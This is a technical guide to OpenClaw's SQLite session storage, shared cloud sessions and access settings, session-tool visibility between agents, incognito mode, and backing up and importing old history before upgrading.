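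The tables themselves have two further safeguards. SQLite normally accepts text in a column meant for numbers, but agent schema 9 switched to `STRICT` tables, which reject values of the wrong type. The design document also adds checks that allow only listed values in certain columns, such as the ones for session status. If a bug in OpenClaw produces a value that breaks either rule, the write fails instead of leaving a bad value in the database to cause trouble later.

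### Reading from the end

Most reads need only the latest part of a conversation. In the October version, OpenClaw reads a limited number of entries from the end of the transcript when someone opens a chat, when it recovers after a restart and when it checks token use, so a conversation with 20,000 entries should open about as quickly as one with 200. By default, `openclaw sessions` and the Gateway also limit lists of sessions to 100 rows, and the command's `--limit all` option removes the limit.

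When a parent scrolls back to older history, the Gateway passes the request to a worker, a separate thread with its own database connection. The worker runs the queries and prepares the messages for display, which leaves the main thread free to receive other messages.

If two people ask for the same page of history before the worker starts on it, they can share one read. The worker doesn't keep finished pages for later requests. Before the Gateway sends a page, it checks again that the session is the same one and that the person is still allowed to see it, since either could have changed while the worker was busy. History from incognito sessions stays in the Gateway's process and never goes to the worker.

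A page of history can require several queries. The worker runs them in one read transaction, so they all read the same state of the database. Otherwise, a message that arrived between two queries could appear among the messages but not in the count.

Even short reads are slow when the data comes from a slow disk. Linux keeps recently used parts of files in spare memory, so in October the Gateway began loading data there before it is needed. It does this only on Linux. Every 15 minutes, it checks a sample of each database file. If less than 80 percent of the sample is in memory, a background worker reads the data that people are likely to want next, including the newest 32 messages of each session active in the last 48 hours. The worker skips large messages and stops after three minutes per database.

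The Gateway also keeps some rows in its own memory. As of 30 November, it discards them when one of its own writes changes the data, but it doesn't look for changes by other programs. If an owner edits a session with SQLite's command-line tool while the Gateway is running, the Gateway may therefore keep using the old values.

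## What the database does for shared cloud sessions

A cloud session is an ordinary OpenClaw session whose coding work runs on a machine other than the Gateway's. According to OpenClaw's *Cloud Sessions*, commands and file edits run on that machine, while the transcript, the model credentials and the last synchronized project files stay with the Gateway. The machine can be a paired device, a computer that someone already owns and has connected to the Gateway, or a cloud worker, a rented machine that OpenClaw releases when the session stops.

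Several people can open the same session, which the developers wanted for their own work. Rudolph writes that they had given their agents more and more of the work on version 2.0, but couldn't bring in a colleague "without losing what the Claw already knew" (a Claw is someone's OpenClaw agent). A colleague could have started a new session and pasted in a summary, but the files the agent had read and the commands that had failed would have stayed in the first session.

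OpenClaw has kept changing these features since August. Its live documentation describes builds newer than version 2.0, so an installation still on v2026.8.1 may behave differently.

### Who can read and who can write

A session has one of four settings, which apply to other people signed in to the same Gateway:

| Setting | What other people can do |
|---|---|
| Shared | Read the session and send messages to the agent |
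| Read-only | Read the session |
| Suggest | Read the session and propose messages for someone else to accept |
| Draft | Nothing yet; the session stays out of their sidebars until its creator publishes it |

Pogorelec lists working in a draft among the permissions one person can give another. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* instead describes a draft as a way to keep unfinished work out of colleagues' view, though administrators can still see it.

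When someone accepts a suggestion, OpenClaw treats it as that person's own message, which runs with their access and appears under their name. The person who suggested it gets only a "Suggested by" label. Anyone accepting a suggestion should read it as carefully as a command they typed themselves.

OpenClaw also records each session's creator, owner and participants. The creator never changes. The owner is the person or agent currently responsible for the session, like the assignee of a GitHub issue. Participants are those who have sent it input, normally up to 32 per session. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes only a permanent owner, so reassignment seems to have been added later.

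Only the creator or an administrator can change who has access to a session. On a Gateway where people see only sessions they've been invited to, the creator can invite a colleague by typing `@` in a message and selecting their name. The Gateway saves the new member's access together with that message. If the notification then fails, the colleague still has access and the sender learns that it wasn't sent.

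Removing a member from a session stops any work they started in it, but changing the session to Draft doesn't stop a reply that an invited member has already started. Pogorelec adds that revoked access can briefly look available, until the browser refreshes or the Gateway rejects an action.

The creator can also switch on public access, which is separate from the four settings. Anyone with the session's normal address can then read its text and images, including later messages, without signing in. Full tool output and file downloads stay private. Switching public access off stops further reading but doesn't remove copies people have already saved.

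### A handover from Ana to Ben

Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix a bug in a GitHub repository and hands the work to her colleague Ben on Friday afternoon.

Ana starts the session by choosing the repository and a cloud worker. This requires the Gateway's administrator permission, `operator.admin`, while a paired device would need only `operator.write`. The worker fetches the repository and creates a branch for the session, and the Gateway then sends Ana's prompt. The agent's requests to the model go through the Gateway, so the worker never receives the model provider's credentials. The worker also sends its transcript entries to the Gateway, which writes them to the agent database. Neither the worker nor Ana's browser opens the database file.

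On Friday, Ana checks that the session is set to Shared, because assigning an owner doesn't give that person access. She then opens the session's menu, chooses "Assign to…" and picks Ben, who can be offline. This sends a `sessions.assignOwner` request, which OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol session control* describes. The Gateway checks that Ana can see the session and saves Ben as its owner, along with who made the change and when. The assignment doesn't copy the transcript or move the work to another machine.

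Ben opens the link that Ana sent him. As OpenClaw notes in its guide to the sidebar, the link grants no access, so he still has to sign in. The Gateway checks his access before loading the history and again before sending it. His browser receives the latest messages in pages of up to 512 KiB and loads older ones as he scrolls up. According to OpenClaw's *Session synchronization and attachment*, every client works with the session on the Gateway instead of keeping an independent copy. If Ben loses his connection, his browser can request only the entries it missed. If it is more than 200 entries behind, it reloads the latest page.

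When Ben writes "carry on with the second test", the Gateway adds his message to the transcript that Ana started and builds the model's context from that transcript. The agent therefore has the same history it would have if Ana had sent the message, even if Ben hasn't loaded the whole conversation. It also has the same gaps, because compaction may have reduced the older part to a summary.

Ana can also keep writing. If she rewinds the conversation to an earlier point while Ben is typing, his browser shows an outdated view. The browser can send the id of the last entry it displayed along with his message, and the Gateway rejects the message if the session has moved to another branch. This check doesn't apply to messages that steer work in progress.

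Ana keeps some control after the handover. She still decides who can see the session, and Ben can stop its work but can't archive it. If Ana has left the company, an administrator has to archive it. The session also keeps the model account she selected, even after `/new`, so Ben's messages can run up charges on Ana's personal account until someone changes the selection. Later turns use Ben's personal instructions because he now owns the session, even when Ana sends the message.

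The work stays on the same cloud worker unless someone moves it. A move interrupts the agent's current turn, and the Gateway normally saves the changed files before it starts work on the new machine. If the worker fails without warning, the transcript is safe, but file changes since the last synchronization can disappear. Ben might then read in the transcript that the agent had fixed a function but find the old version in the restored files.

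### Records of the repository and its checkpoints

Ana's session began directly from GitHub, so the Gateway has no working copy of the project. It needs enough information to rebuild her work on a replacement machine. OpenClaw keeps this in the shared-state database, in a table named `session_repository_workspaces`. The September schema reference lists these details for each row:

- the agent and the session key
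- the repository's address, the branch or other reference that Ana requested, and the session's own branch
- the exact commit from which the work started, with a list of its files
- what setup the session needs
- a pointer to the latest accepted checkpoint, and a revision number

The session's row in the agent database has only an id, `repositoryWorkspaceId`, that points to this record.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the work. OpenClaw stores its files outside SQLite, in a bare Git repository at `state/repository-workspaces/<workspace-id>.git`, which has Git's stored data but no folder of files to edit. The checkpoint includes a complete list of the project's files but the contents of only those that changed. If the agent changed three files in a project of 5,000, a replacement worker gets those three from the checkpoint and downloads the rest from GitHub. If the original commit has disappeared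 from GitHub, OpenClaw can't restore the full project.

A second table, `github_repository_publication_requests`, records requests to publish the work on GitHub. Each request refers to one fixed checkpoint, so it can't include edits the agent makes later. Resetting the session keeps the repository record and the checkpoint but ends unfinished requests.

Checkpoints don't expire. They survive stopping, archiving and resetting a session, and OpenClaw removes them only when someone deletes the session. The conversation, the workspace record and the changed files are stored across two databases and a Git repository, so a backup has to include all three stores. SQLite's transactions don't cover the Git files.

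OpenClaw created both tables without raising the schema version. Older builds ignore these tables, but they may not be able to continue a session that started from a repository, even if their schema version matches.

### Whether sharing was a reason for SQLite

The project doesn't appear to have given sharing as a reason for adopting SQLite. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the detailed release notes for version 2.0, lists the new storage under "Stored Data and Backups" and describes its benefit as being able to check backups before an emergency. It covers cloud workers separately, under "Remote computers and devices".

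Sharing didn't strictly require a new database either. The Gateway already owned the sessions when they were in text files, and several apps could read the same session through it. The developers could probably have added owners and access settings to `sessions.json` with enough work.

SQLite makes a shared session easier to run. Adding an owner or member is a small change to stored data, and on a busy Gateway these changes come on top of everyone's messages. The old format would have required rewriting the whole index for each change. Inviting someone with `@` also requires saving the message and that person's access together, which SQLite can do in a single transaction.

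The order of development is consistent with this. Pull request #98236 moved sessions into SQLite, and #104401 laid the foundations for cloud workers. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, so the developers started on session storage first, though not necessarily with sharing in mind.

### People who share an agent have to trust each other

OpenClaw describes session ownership and visibility in the sidebar as "usability features, not security boundaries". Pogorelec also warns that the sharing controls don't provide tenant isolation, the kind of separation a hosting company keeps between its customers.

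Anyone who can operate an agent can make it do whatever it is able to do. Suppose Ben can only read Ana's session, but can start his own sessions with the same agent. If the agent can open the project's files and send email, Ben can ask it to do both from his own session, and he could still do so if Ana's session were hidden from him.

Agents also have tools for listing, reading and writing to other sessions. The setting `tools.sessions.visibility` decides how far those tools reach. An older edition of the documentation, which OpenClaw wrote before version 2.0, gives these values:

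| Value | Sessions the agent's tools can reach |
|---|---|
| `self` | The current session |
| `tree` | The current session and those it started |
| `agent` | All sessions of the same agent |
| `all` | Sessions of other agents too, if a separate setting allows access between agents |

The default then was `tree`. According to *CVE-2026-27004* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, releases before 2026.2.15 had already let these tools reach more sessions than some operators of shared agents intended. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) rates the issue medium severity, at 6.9.

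Since version 2.0, OpenClaw has widened default access between sessions twice. In v2026.8.2, it let sessions outside a sandbox (a restricted environment for running tools) work with all other sessions of the same agent, including retained sessions from scheduled jobs, but it still restricted access between agents. It removed that restriction the next month in *v2026.9.2*. In that release's upgrade note for shared Gateways, OpenClaw warns that where the settings are missing, agents with session tools can read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts.

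A wider default is reasonable on a personal installation, because an agent is more useful when it can look up what another agent found last week, and all the conversations belong to one person. On a shared Gateway, the same default could let Ben's agent quote from Ana's conversations with her own agent. Separate database files for the two agents don't prevent this, because the Gateway can open both.

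An owner who wants the narrower behaviour has to set it explicitly in `openclaw.json`:

```json5
{
  tools: {
    sessions: { visibility: "tree" },
  },
}
```

The v2026.9.2 notes also recommend reviewing which pairs of agents may access each other. The project recommends separate Gateways for people who don't trust one another.

### Incognito sessions and browser copies

Incognito mode is off by default. When it's on, the conversation stays in the Gateway's memory and disappears when the Gateway restarts. OpenClaw doesn't write the conversation to the normal transcript or automatically add it to the agent's memory on disk. Incognito mode also turns off a feature that prepares titles in ordinary sessions by sending up to 1,000 characters of an unsent first message to a model provider.

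Pogorelec lists what an incognito session still exposes. The model provider receives every message the person sends, and whoever operates the Gateway can watch the conversation live. Tools can still write files and use outside services, so if the agent saves a letter it was asked to write, the file remains after the conversation is gone. OpenClaw also keeps audit records of the activity, though without the content.

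For ordinary sessions, the browser app keeps an unencrypted partial transcript outside the Gateway, in the browser's profile folder. Anyone who can read that folder may be able to read the saved messages without signing in to OpenClaw. The Gateway's database file permissions, backups and deletions don't cover this copy. On a shared computer, the obvious precautions are separate operating-system accounts and disk encryption. After Ana removes Ben from a session, part of the conversation could remain in his browser profile, because removing his access on the Gateway doesn't by itself erase files on his laptop.

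Cloud providers can also hold copies of project files. For sessions that start from a project folder on the Gateway, OpenClaw can save an image of a prepared worker, including the project's committed files, so that later sessions start faster. It does this by default for many Linux workers, and `settings.warmImage: false` turns it off. An owner with private code should check this setting, even though the conversation stays on the Gateway.

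### One Gateway and the option of PostgreSQL

Everyone in a shared session connects to the same Gateway. If the Gateway stops, Ana and Ben both lose access to the live session until it restarts. Because PostgreSQL runs as a server, it might seem to avoid this by letting several Gateways use the same data.

OpenClaw's September schema reference already mentions preparation for another database. OpenClaw's *Storage changes and release preflight*, written when SQLite was still the only supported store, describes the plan in more detail. The plan's first goal was to let one Gateway keep its data on a remote server. Running several active Gateways would need a separate design, because a shared database doesn't coordinate everything a Gateway does.

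A Gateway keeps its queue of waiting writes in its own memory. If Ana and Ben used two Gateways and wrote to the same session at once, each Gateway could find its own queue empty and start a run. PostgreSQL might store every row correctly while two copies of the agent edited the same files or sent the same email. The Gateways would have to agree on which one owned the session before either called the model.

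Even with one Gateway, replacing SQLite with PostgreSQL requires more than changing the connection address. In SQLite, `BEGIN IMMEDIATE` keeps other writers out between a transaction's read and its write. PostgreSQL's default isolation level allows other transactions to commit in between, so two reads within one transaction can return different results. The developers therefore have to decide which isolation level each operation needs and when to retry a transaction.

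JSON is another difficulty because PostgreSQL's `jsonb` type can change spacing and field order, while some OpenClaw code depends on getting back exactly the same text. OpenClaw also still uses a database's path to help identify which store it has opened, and a database on a server has no such path.

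## Preparing an existing installation for the upgrade

On 31 August 2026, the day after version 2.0 came out, Pogorelec advised users to find out what the upgrade does to their data before installing it, and to make a verified backup, because the upgrade can be only partly reversed. To return to a file-backed release, users first have to restore the old transcripts with the new program, and newer conversations are not carried over.

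The command `openclaw backup create --verify` doesn't protect the conversations on a file-backed installation. According to OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery*, the archive leaves out JSONL transcripts even when nothing is writing to them any more. The owner therefore also needs to copy the whole state directory (the folder with OpenClaw's data, usually `~/.openclaw`) while the Gateway is stopped.

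### Backup commands in older releases

The `openclaw backup` command first appeared in v2026.3.8 on 9 March 2026, according to realvco's *v2026.3.8* (2026), a third-party summary of that release. On older versions, the owner can only make a backup by copying the files.

OpenClaw's *Backup*, in the edition that shipped with release 2026.6.9, lists these commands:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
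| `openclaw backup create` | Writes a dated `.tar.gz` archive |
| `openclaw backup create --output <folder>` | Writes it to a chosen folder |
| `openclaw backup create --verify` | Checks the archive after writing it |
| `openclaw backup create --dry-run --json` | Previews what the archive would include |
| `openclaw backup create --no-include-workspace` | Leaves out the agents' workspaces |
| `openclaw backup create --only-config` | Saves only the configuration file |
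| `openclaw backup verify <archive>` | Checks an existing archive |

An edition of OpenClaw's *Backup* from around July, when the last file-backed releases came out, lists the same commands. Neither edition lists a restore command, but `tar` can unpack the archive, and later releases can still read it.

Both editions list active session transcripts among the files with no restoration value, although on those releases a transcript was the only copy of a conversation. Under the current rules, the command skips every file ending in `.jsonl` or `.log` in an agent's `sessions` folder, including finished transcripts, even though the word "active" suggests those are kept. `sessions.json` doesn't match the rule, so it should be in the archive. Restoring only that archive would probably produce a list of sessions with no messages.

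### The steps in order

The first step is to write down the installed release, because neither backup contains the program in a form that is easy to reinstall. `openclaw --version` reports the version of the command-line program, but the Gateway service may run from a different installation on the same machine, so OpenClaw recommends comparing the result with the output of `openclaw status` and `openclaw gateway status --deep`.

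Users should also complete unfinished device pairings before upgrading. According to OpenClaw's notes for version 2.0, the upgrade doesn't import pending pairing requests or bootstrap codes. Users should also let the outgoing message queue empty before making a backup, since the backup command skips the queue's files.

On macOS or Linux, with everything in its default place, the rest looks like this:

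```
openclaw --version
openclaw gateway status --deep
openclaw gateway stop

mkdir -p ~/Backups/openclaw
chmod 700 ~/Backups/openclaw
openclaw backup create --output ~/Backups/openclaw --verify
tar -czf ~/Backups/openclaw/full-copy.tar.gz -C ~ .openclaw
```

The last line makes the second copy. OpenClaw recommends a filesystem, volume or virtual machine snapshot for this. On an ordinary laptop, `tar` does much the same, as long as nothing is writing to the folder. OpenClaw's *SQLite maintenance and session migration* points out that on Linux, processes the Gateway started can keep running after it stops, so it's worth checking the service's status before copying.

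The `tar` command covers only `~/.openclaw`. The backup command also uses the configuration file to find workspaces elsewhere, but the July edition doesn't mention agent folders outside the state directory. An owner who has moved an agent folder with the `agentDir` setting should therefore copy it by hand.

Two more commands show whether the transcripts are in the second copy:

```
find ~/.openclaw -name '*.jsonl' | wc -l
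tar -tzf ~/Backups/openclaw/full-copy.tar.gz | grep -c '\.jsonl$'
```

The two numbers should match. If the second is zero, the copy has no conversations in it.

Both archives should then go to another machine or an external drive in case the original disk fails. They can contain logins for model providers and messaging accounts, so the destination should be encrypted. The Gateway should stay off until the upgrade, because the archives will not include anything it writes after they are made.

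`openclaw update --dry-run` previews the update and reports any problems the updater can detect. Version 2.0 includes fixes that stop these previews from changing local state, which implies that previews in some older releases could change it. Users on a file-backed release should therefore make the backup before running the preview.

### What verification proves

The June and July releases check that the backup archive has exactly one manifest (a file that lists the backed-up sources), that none of its paths lead outside the extraction folder, and that everything the manifest declares is present. These checks can catch an incomplete archive, but they don't detect missing transcripts, because the backup command is designed to leave those out.

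In newer releases, verification also opens the database snapshots and checks that each is intact, has the expected role and belongs to the right agent, according to an edition of OpenClaw's *Backup* written after v2026.11.3. An archive made before these checks existed may produce `sqliteInventoryVerified: false`, which means that it has no list of databases to compare against, not that it is damaged.

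OpenClaw has also changed how it makes the snapshots. In July it used SQLite's `VACUUM INTO`, which writes a compact copy of a database to a new file. Newer releases first copy the database with SQLite's online-backup method, which works while the program is running and includes committed changes still in the write-ahead log. They then compact the copy, which removes remnants of deleted data.

The snapshot of the shared-state database leaves out the queue of outgoing messages, so a restored Gateway won't resend old messages, but it also can't send the ones that were still waiting.

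Ordinary files get a weaker check. OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades* notes that verifying a whole archive doesn't check their contents against hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's data. The archive could still pass if a workspace file was damaged before the backup, or later replaced in the archive with another file of the same name. Verification is similarly limited for SQLite files that OpenClaw doesn't manage, such as those from unrelated programs. OpenClaw copies them as plain bytes and names them in a warning.

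An owner can cover part of this gap by recording a hash of each archive as soon as it is complete:

```
shasum -a 256 ~/Backups/openclaw/*.tar.gz
```

On many Linux systems, the command is `sha256sum`. Running it again on the archives on the external drive shows whether they were copied unchanged, but it can't detect damage from before the backup.

### Copying a database while it is in use

Suppose that after the upgrade the owner makes a quick backup by copying `openclaw-agent.sqlite` while the Gateway is running:

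```
17:40  SQLite merges the log into openclaw-agent.sqlite
17:52  The parent's question goes into openclaw-agent.sqlite-wal
17:53  The agent's answer goes into openclaw-agent.sqlite-wal
18:00  The owner copies openclaw-agent.sqlite
```

The copy opens without an error, but the conversation in it ends at 17:40. By default, SQLite tries to merge the log into the database once the log reaches 1,000 pages, or about 4 MB at the usual page size. Saving a message adds a full copy of each page it changes, usually several, to the log, so it might hold a few hundred recent messages at most. OpenClaw may use a different limit.

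Copying both files one after the other isn't safe either. Between the two copies, SQLite could merge the log into the database and start reusing it, which would pair an old database with a newer log. The backup might then be damaged or missing changes.

When a program closes a database properly, SQLite normally merges the log into the database and deletes the log file, so the full copy should wait until the Gateway has stopped. If a `-wal` file remains, perhaps after a crash, it has to stay with its database. The `tar` command above copies both. On a file-backed release, the agent database may already hold logins, so these precautions are worthwhile before the upgrade too.

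### Full backups since v2026.10.1

OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* lists full backups among the release's main changes. By late November, the backup command could restore a complete archive into an empty folder, upload archives to a storage location and delete old ones on a schedule. Archives also included agent folders outside the state directory and the files that `openclaw.json` loads with `$include`. It's unclear how many of these features came with v2026.10.1.

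None of this helps with the first upgrade from a file-backed release, because the old program makes that backup. A "full" backup also leaves out the old transcripts, since the late November rules still skip `.jsonl` files in the `sessions` folders. For an installation already on SQLite, the new archives are much better because they include snapshots of the databases that hold the conversations. They also include transcripts that OpenClaw has moved to cold storage.

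### Node.js and its copy of SQLite

OpenClaw uses the SQLite module in Node.js, so its storage also depends on the Node version. Pogorelec reports that fresh command-line installations of version 2.0 move to Node 22.22.2. OpenClaw's release notes list a change that recommends and installs Node 26 for new installations. Neither version is necessarily the minimum for an upgrade, so the owner should go by the range the updater reports.

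The same notes warn that "OpenClaw does not upgrade Node for you." The owner can find the version in use with this command:

```
node -p "process.execPath + ' ' + process.version"
```

It prints the location and version of the Node program that the terminal uses. The Gateway service can use a different one, and changing the terminal's version doesn't change the service's. If several installations exist, `type -a openclaw node` lists them on macOS and Linux.

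In version 2.0, supported update paths check Node before replacing anything and leave the old program usable if the check fails. But an upgrade from v2026.7.1 starts with that release's updater, which may lack some of these checks. People who have that release and version 11 of the package manager pnpm also need to run `pnpm add -g openclaw@latest` manually. This command replaces the program, so the backups have to be made first.

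On Fedora and some related Linux systems, it makes sense to skip v2026.8.1 and install a later release. The distribution's Node package can cause trouble, probably because it is built to use the system's copy of SQLite instead of the one Node usually includes. Since *v2026.8.2*, the installer can leave that package alone and use a separate runtime that is safe for OpenClaw's databases.

Retired settings can also delay an upgrade. According to the version 2.0 notes, owners whose configuration contains them should run `openclaw doctor --fix` before 18 September 2026. Anyone upgrading after that date should keep the old `openclaw.json` in case some settings need converting by hand.

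### Hard-linked files

A hard link is a second name for a file on disk, so a change made through one name also appears under the other. Some backup and deduplication tools use hard links to save space, and `cp -al` creates a folder of them.

OpenClaw's Doctor refuses to import a `sessions.json` or transcript that has another hard link, because the other name may belong to a snapshot that someone wants to keep unchanged. An owner who used `cp -al` for the backup would therefore cause the refusal, and would also have a backup that isn't independent of the original. This command finds affected files in advance:

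```
find ~/.openclaw/agents/*/sessions -type f -links +1
```

Doctor reports the file's path and the number of links but doesn't search for the other names. The owner doesn't need to find them either. The fix is to replace the reported name with a fresh copy while the Gateway is stopped and a verified backup exists:

```
cd ~/.openclaw/agents/main/sessions
cp -p sessions.json sessions.json.new
cmp sessions.json sessions.json.new
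ls -l sessions.json.new
mv sessions.json.new sessions.json
```

`cmp` prints nothing if the contents match, and the number after the permissions in the `ls` output should be 1. After the `mv` command, the old file still exists under its other name. This method is only for files that no import has touched. After an interrupted import, OpenClaw relies on details of the original files, and replacing them with copies can prevent their recovery.

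### Containers and other volumes

Upgrading a container installation usually replaces the whole image, including the old backup command, so the owner should make the backup with the old image before upgrading. If the Gateway is the container's main process, stopping it also stops the container, so the backup has to run in a temporary container that uses the old image and the same data volume.

By default, the backup command writes the archive to the current folder, which may be deleted with the container. `--output` should point to a mounted folder outside the state directory, since OpenClaw rejects destinations inside the folders it is backing up.

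Requesting an exact version is safer than using a moving tag such as `latest`. In later releases, the Gateway imports old conversations when it starts, so an unplanned image update could trigger the import before anyone has made a backup.

External drives can cause a different problem. The late November version of the backup command needs a destination that supports hard links, and many USB drives are formatted with exFAT, which doesn't support them. The June and July versions fall back to an ordinary copy. With a newer release, the owner can create the archive on the internal disk and then copy it to the external drive.

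### Disk space for 4 GB of transcripts

The import needs room for several versions of the history at once. OpenClaw warns that the new database can be larger than the JSONL files, and promises no fixed ratio. The sizes below are therefore planning assumptions for an installation with 4 GB of transcripts:

| Item | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | Doctor moves them after the import and makes no second copy | 4 GB, already in use |
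| Full copy | Compression saves nothing | 4 GB |
| Standard backup | The archive is 1 GB, and OpenClaw briefly needs room for two | 2 GB |
| Temporary import database | 25 percent larger than the transcripts, with all of them staged at once | 5 GB |
| New agent database | 25 percent larger than the transcripts | 5 GB |
| Write-ahead log | Grows as large as the new database | 5 GB |

The import needs 15 GB of free space if the backups are on another drive, including 5 GB for the temporary database, or 21 GB if everything is on one disk. The actual requirement could be far lower, because JSONL usually compresses well and the log may stay much smaller than the space allowed for it. That allowance also leaves some room for compacting the database afterwards.

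These figures are based on the import process described in OpenClaw's later documentation, which avoids making an extra full copy of the original transcripts. Earlier importers may have made that copy, so someone upgrading to v2026.8.1 itself should allow another 4 GB.

The temporary database goes on the system's temporary volume, which can be much smaller than the main disk. On some Linux systems `/tmp` is held in memory, and a 5 GB file there could use up the machine's RAM. These commands show the size of the session folders and the free space on both volumes:

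```
du -sh ~/.openclaw/agents/*/sessions
df -h ~/.openclaw /tmp
```

If `/tmp` is too small, setting the `TMPDIR` environment variable to a private folder on a larger disk should help, because Node programs on macOS and Linux normally use it to choose their temporary folder. Doctor doesn't need to keep the whole 4 GB in memory during the import, but it reads each record in full, so one very large tool result can still use a lot of RAM.

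## Importing the old history and checking the result

Most owners can import their old conversations with one command, `openclaw doctor --fix`. They run it with the new program, after making both backups and while the Gateway is off. The whole sequence looks like this:

```
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw update
openclaw gateway stop
openclaw doctor --fix
openclaw doctor --session-sqlite inspect --session-sqlite-all-agents
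openclaw gateway start
```

The updater may start the Gateway when it finishes, so the sequence stops the Gateway a second time. The updater can also run Doctor, which leaves little for the separate `doctor --fix` to do. People who installed OpenClaw with a package manager or as a container image update it that way instead of with `openclaw update`. The `inspect` command counts what is in the new databases, so the owner can compare the counts with the old files before anyone messages the agent again.

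These commands have to run on the Gateway's machine, under the account that owns its data. When run with `sudo`, Doctor may look in the administrator's home directory, find no old sessions there and report no problem. According to OpenClaw's documentation of 8 September 2026, Doctor warns when it is using an unusual state directory and the default one also exists, but it doesn't search other accounts' home directories.

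`doctor --fix` also removes lock files left by earlier crashes. It deletes a lock if the process that created it has died or if its process ID now belongs to another program. It keeps locks that a running OpenClaw process still owns, so a lock that remains suggests that the Gateway hasn't fully stopped. On Linux, Doctor can't start its maintenance until every process the Gateway service started has exited.

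Doctor can take a while on a large installation. In the October version, it checks each existing database before changing its table layout and prints a progress line every ten seconds during long checks. If a configured agent's database still has an old layout at the end, Doctor prints the database's path and exits with an error instead of printing `Doctor complete`.

It's better to install v2026.8.2 or later than v2026.8.1, because OpenClaw's notes for v2026.8.2 list several fixes to this part of the upgrade. Before these fixes, Doctor could block the Gateway from starting after an import because it still had the databases open. It could also restart the Gateway before the updater was ready. Updates now stop with an error if the session import is incomplete.

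### Whether the Gateway imports old files by itself

In v2026.8.1, starting the Gateway doesn't import old conversations. According to OpenClaw's documentation of 9 September, if the Gateway finds old session files at startup, it doesn't become ready and prints the `doctor --fix` command to run. The v2026.8.2 notes still mention session migrations that block startup, so that release seems to have worked the same way.

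Later releases do import them. According to OpenClaw's page on session migration, by 25 October the Gateway ran Doctor's import at startup, before checking whether it was ready to accept messages. The page doesn't name the release that introduced this. OpenClaw had published v2026.10.1 by 12 October, so anyone installing that release or a newer one should assume the first start can trigger the import.

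Another page in OpenClaw's documentation, also from 25 October, still has the sentence "Gateway startup does not import them." That sentence was already in the 10 September edition, so the developers probably forgot to update it.

| Release | What the Gateway does with old session files at startup |
|---|---|
| v2026.8.1 | Refuses to become ready and prints the Doctor command |
| v2026.8.2 | Apparently the same |
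| Releases current on 25 October | Imports them through Doctor, then checks readiness |

Version 2.0 did make some other changes automatically, which may have added to the confusion. According to its notes for v2026.8.1, OpenClaw applies safe configuration changes at startup. The Gateway could also import the old file that identifies the device. In containers, it ran a wider set of "safe state migrations" when it first started on a new version. The September documentation doesn't list session files as an exception to the rule against importing at startup, so container owners on v2026.8.1 should run the new image once with `openclaw doctor --fix`, using the same mounted data, before starting it normally.

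The sequence above works whether the Gateway refuses to start or imports the history automatically. On v2026.8.1, starting the Gateway too early shouldn't harm the history, but the system's service manager may keep restarting the Gateway after it refuses. OpenClaw's notes for v2026.9.3 describe a fix for these refusals, which could previously count as crashes and lead OpenClaw to hold back its messaging channels. On a release that imports automatically, starting the Gateway too early can begin the import before the owner has checked what Doctor will import.

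Automatic import doesn't work if Doctor can't read the index. In the October version, the damaged `sessions.json` and its transcripts stay where they are, and the Gateway fails to become ready at every start until someone repairs the file.

### Inside an import

Doctor first takes the same lock that the Gateway takes at startup, so the two can't work on the data at the same time. It then looks for `sessions.json` and the transcripts in each agent's folder and in `~/.openclaw/sessions/`, where very old installations may have them, and reads them.

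Doctor parses the transcripts one record at a time and puts them in a temporary SQLite database. This staging database is private to the import, so the Gateway never uses it. Staging saves memory and lets Doctor make repairs without changing the original files.

One such repair handles transcripts affected by a bug in release 2026.4.24, which could leave two copies of a user's message. One copy was on an abandoned branch and also contained internal text from OpenClaw. The other had only what the user had written, and the conversation continued from there. Doctor keeps the branch with the second copy, so the repaired transcript can have fewer entries than the original file has lines.

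Doctor also makes this repair outside the import, where it saves a backup beside the transcript and rewrites the file. During an import, it makes the repair in the staging database instead.

Next, Doctor writes the sessions and transcript entries to the agent database. It compares the result with the source before moving any original files. According to the September documentation, it checks the session rows and the number of entries in each transcript.

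If the check succeeds, Doctor writes a migration manifest in this folder:

```
~/.openclaw/session-sqlite-migration-runs/
```

The manifest records each file's original path (`sourcePath`) and its path in the archive (`archivePath`). For the homework conversation, `sourcePath` would be the path of its `.jsonl` file in `agents/main/sessions/`. Doctor writes the manifest before it moves the files, so if the power fails between two moves, a later run can look in both places for each file. If Doctor moved the files first, a crash could leave transcripts in the archive with no record of where they belonged.

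Doctor moves the originals within the same filesystem. The archive and its manifests should stay exactly as Doctor left them. The later import records for an archived index include the file's size, modification time, SHA-256 hash and inode (the filesystem's number for that file). Even saving the file unchanged in an editor can therefore prevent Doctor from recognising it.

Finally, Doctor merges the write-ahead log into the agent database and, if the database supports it, frees unused space. It checks the database's integrity and foreign keys before and after this cleanup.

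### What an interruption leaves behind

The order of these stages largely determines what is on disk if the computer loses power or someone closes the terminal during the import:

| Interrupted while Doctor is | Original files | Imported history in the agent database |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, staging or repairing | All in their old places | None from this run |
| Writing to the agent database | All in their old places | Possibly some sessions |
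| Comparing the result | All in their old places | All the sessions it was importing |
| Moving the originals | Some in the archive, the rest in their old places | Complete |
| Cleaning up the database | In the archive | Complete, though the file may be larger than necessary |

The table describes one agent. When an import covers several agents, one agent's files may already be in the archive while another's have not been moved there yet.

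Doctor never resumes from the staging database. A second attempt reads the original files again and also uses any sessions the first attempt saved. The owner therefore shouldn't delete the half-filled agent database to get a clean start, especially since it may contain logins and other data. The owner also shouldn't tidy up the `sessions` folder by hand after an interruption.

If the power failed, the owner can run the same command again with the Gateway still off. The index and any transcripts already in the archive can still be restored after a retry. If Doctor reports that an import failed after moving files, OpenClaw recommends its `recover` mode instead.

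The best way to stop Doctor is to press Ctrl+C once and wait. The October version records the interruption, cancels its integrity check and finishes any repair already under way before it exits. A forced kill prevents this and may also leave the staging database, which contains a copy of private conversations, in the system's temporary folder.

Before v2026.8.1, a killed process could leave a record that it was still in charge of a migration, and that record could stop the Gateway from starting. OpenClaw's list of fixes for that release includes one for this problem and one for a fault that made the Gateway crash repeatedly during agent database migrations.

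### Importing by hand

Doctor also has separate modes for working with session history:

| Mode | What it does | Does it change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| `inspect` | Counts what is in SQLite and reports on any old files it finds | No |
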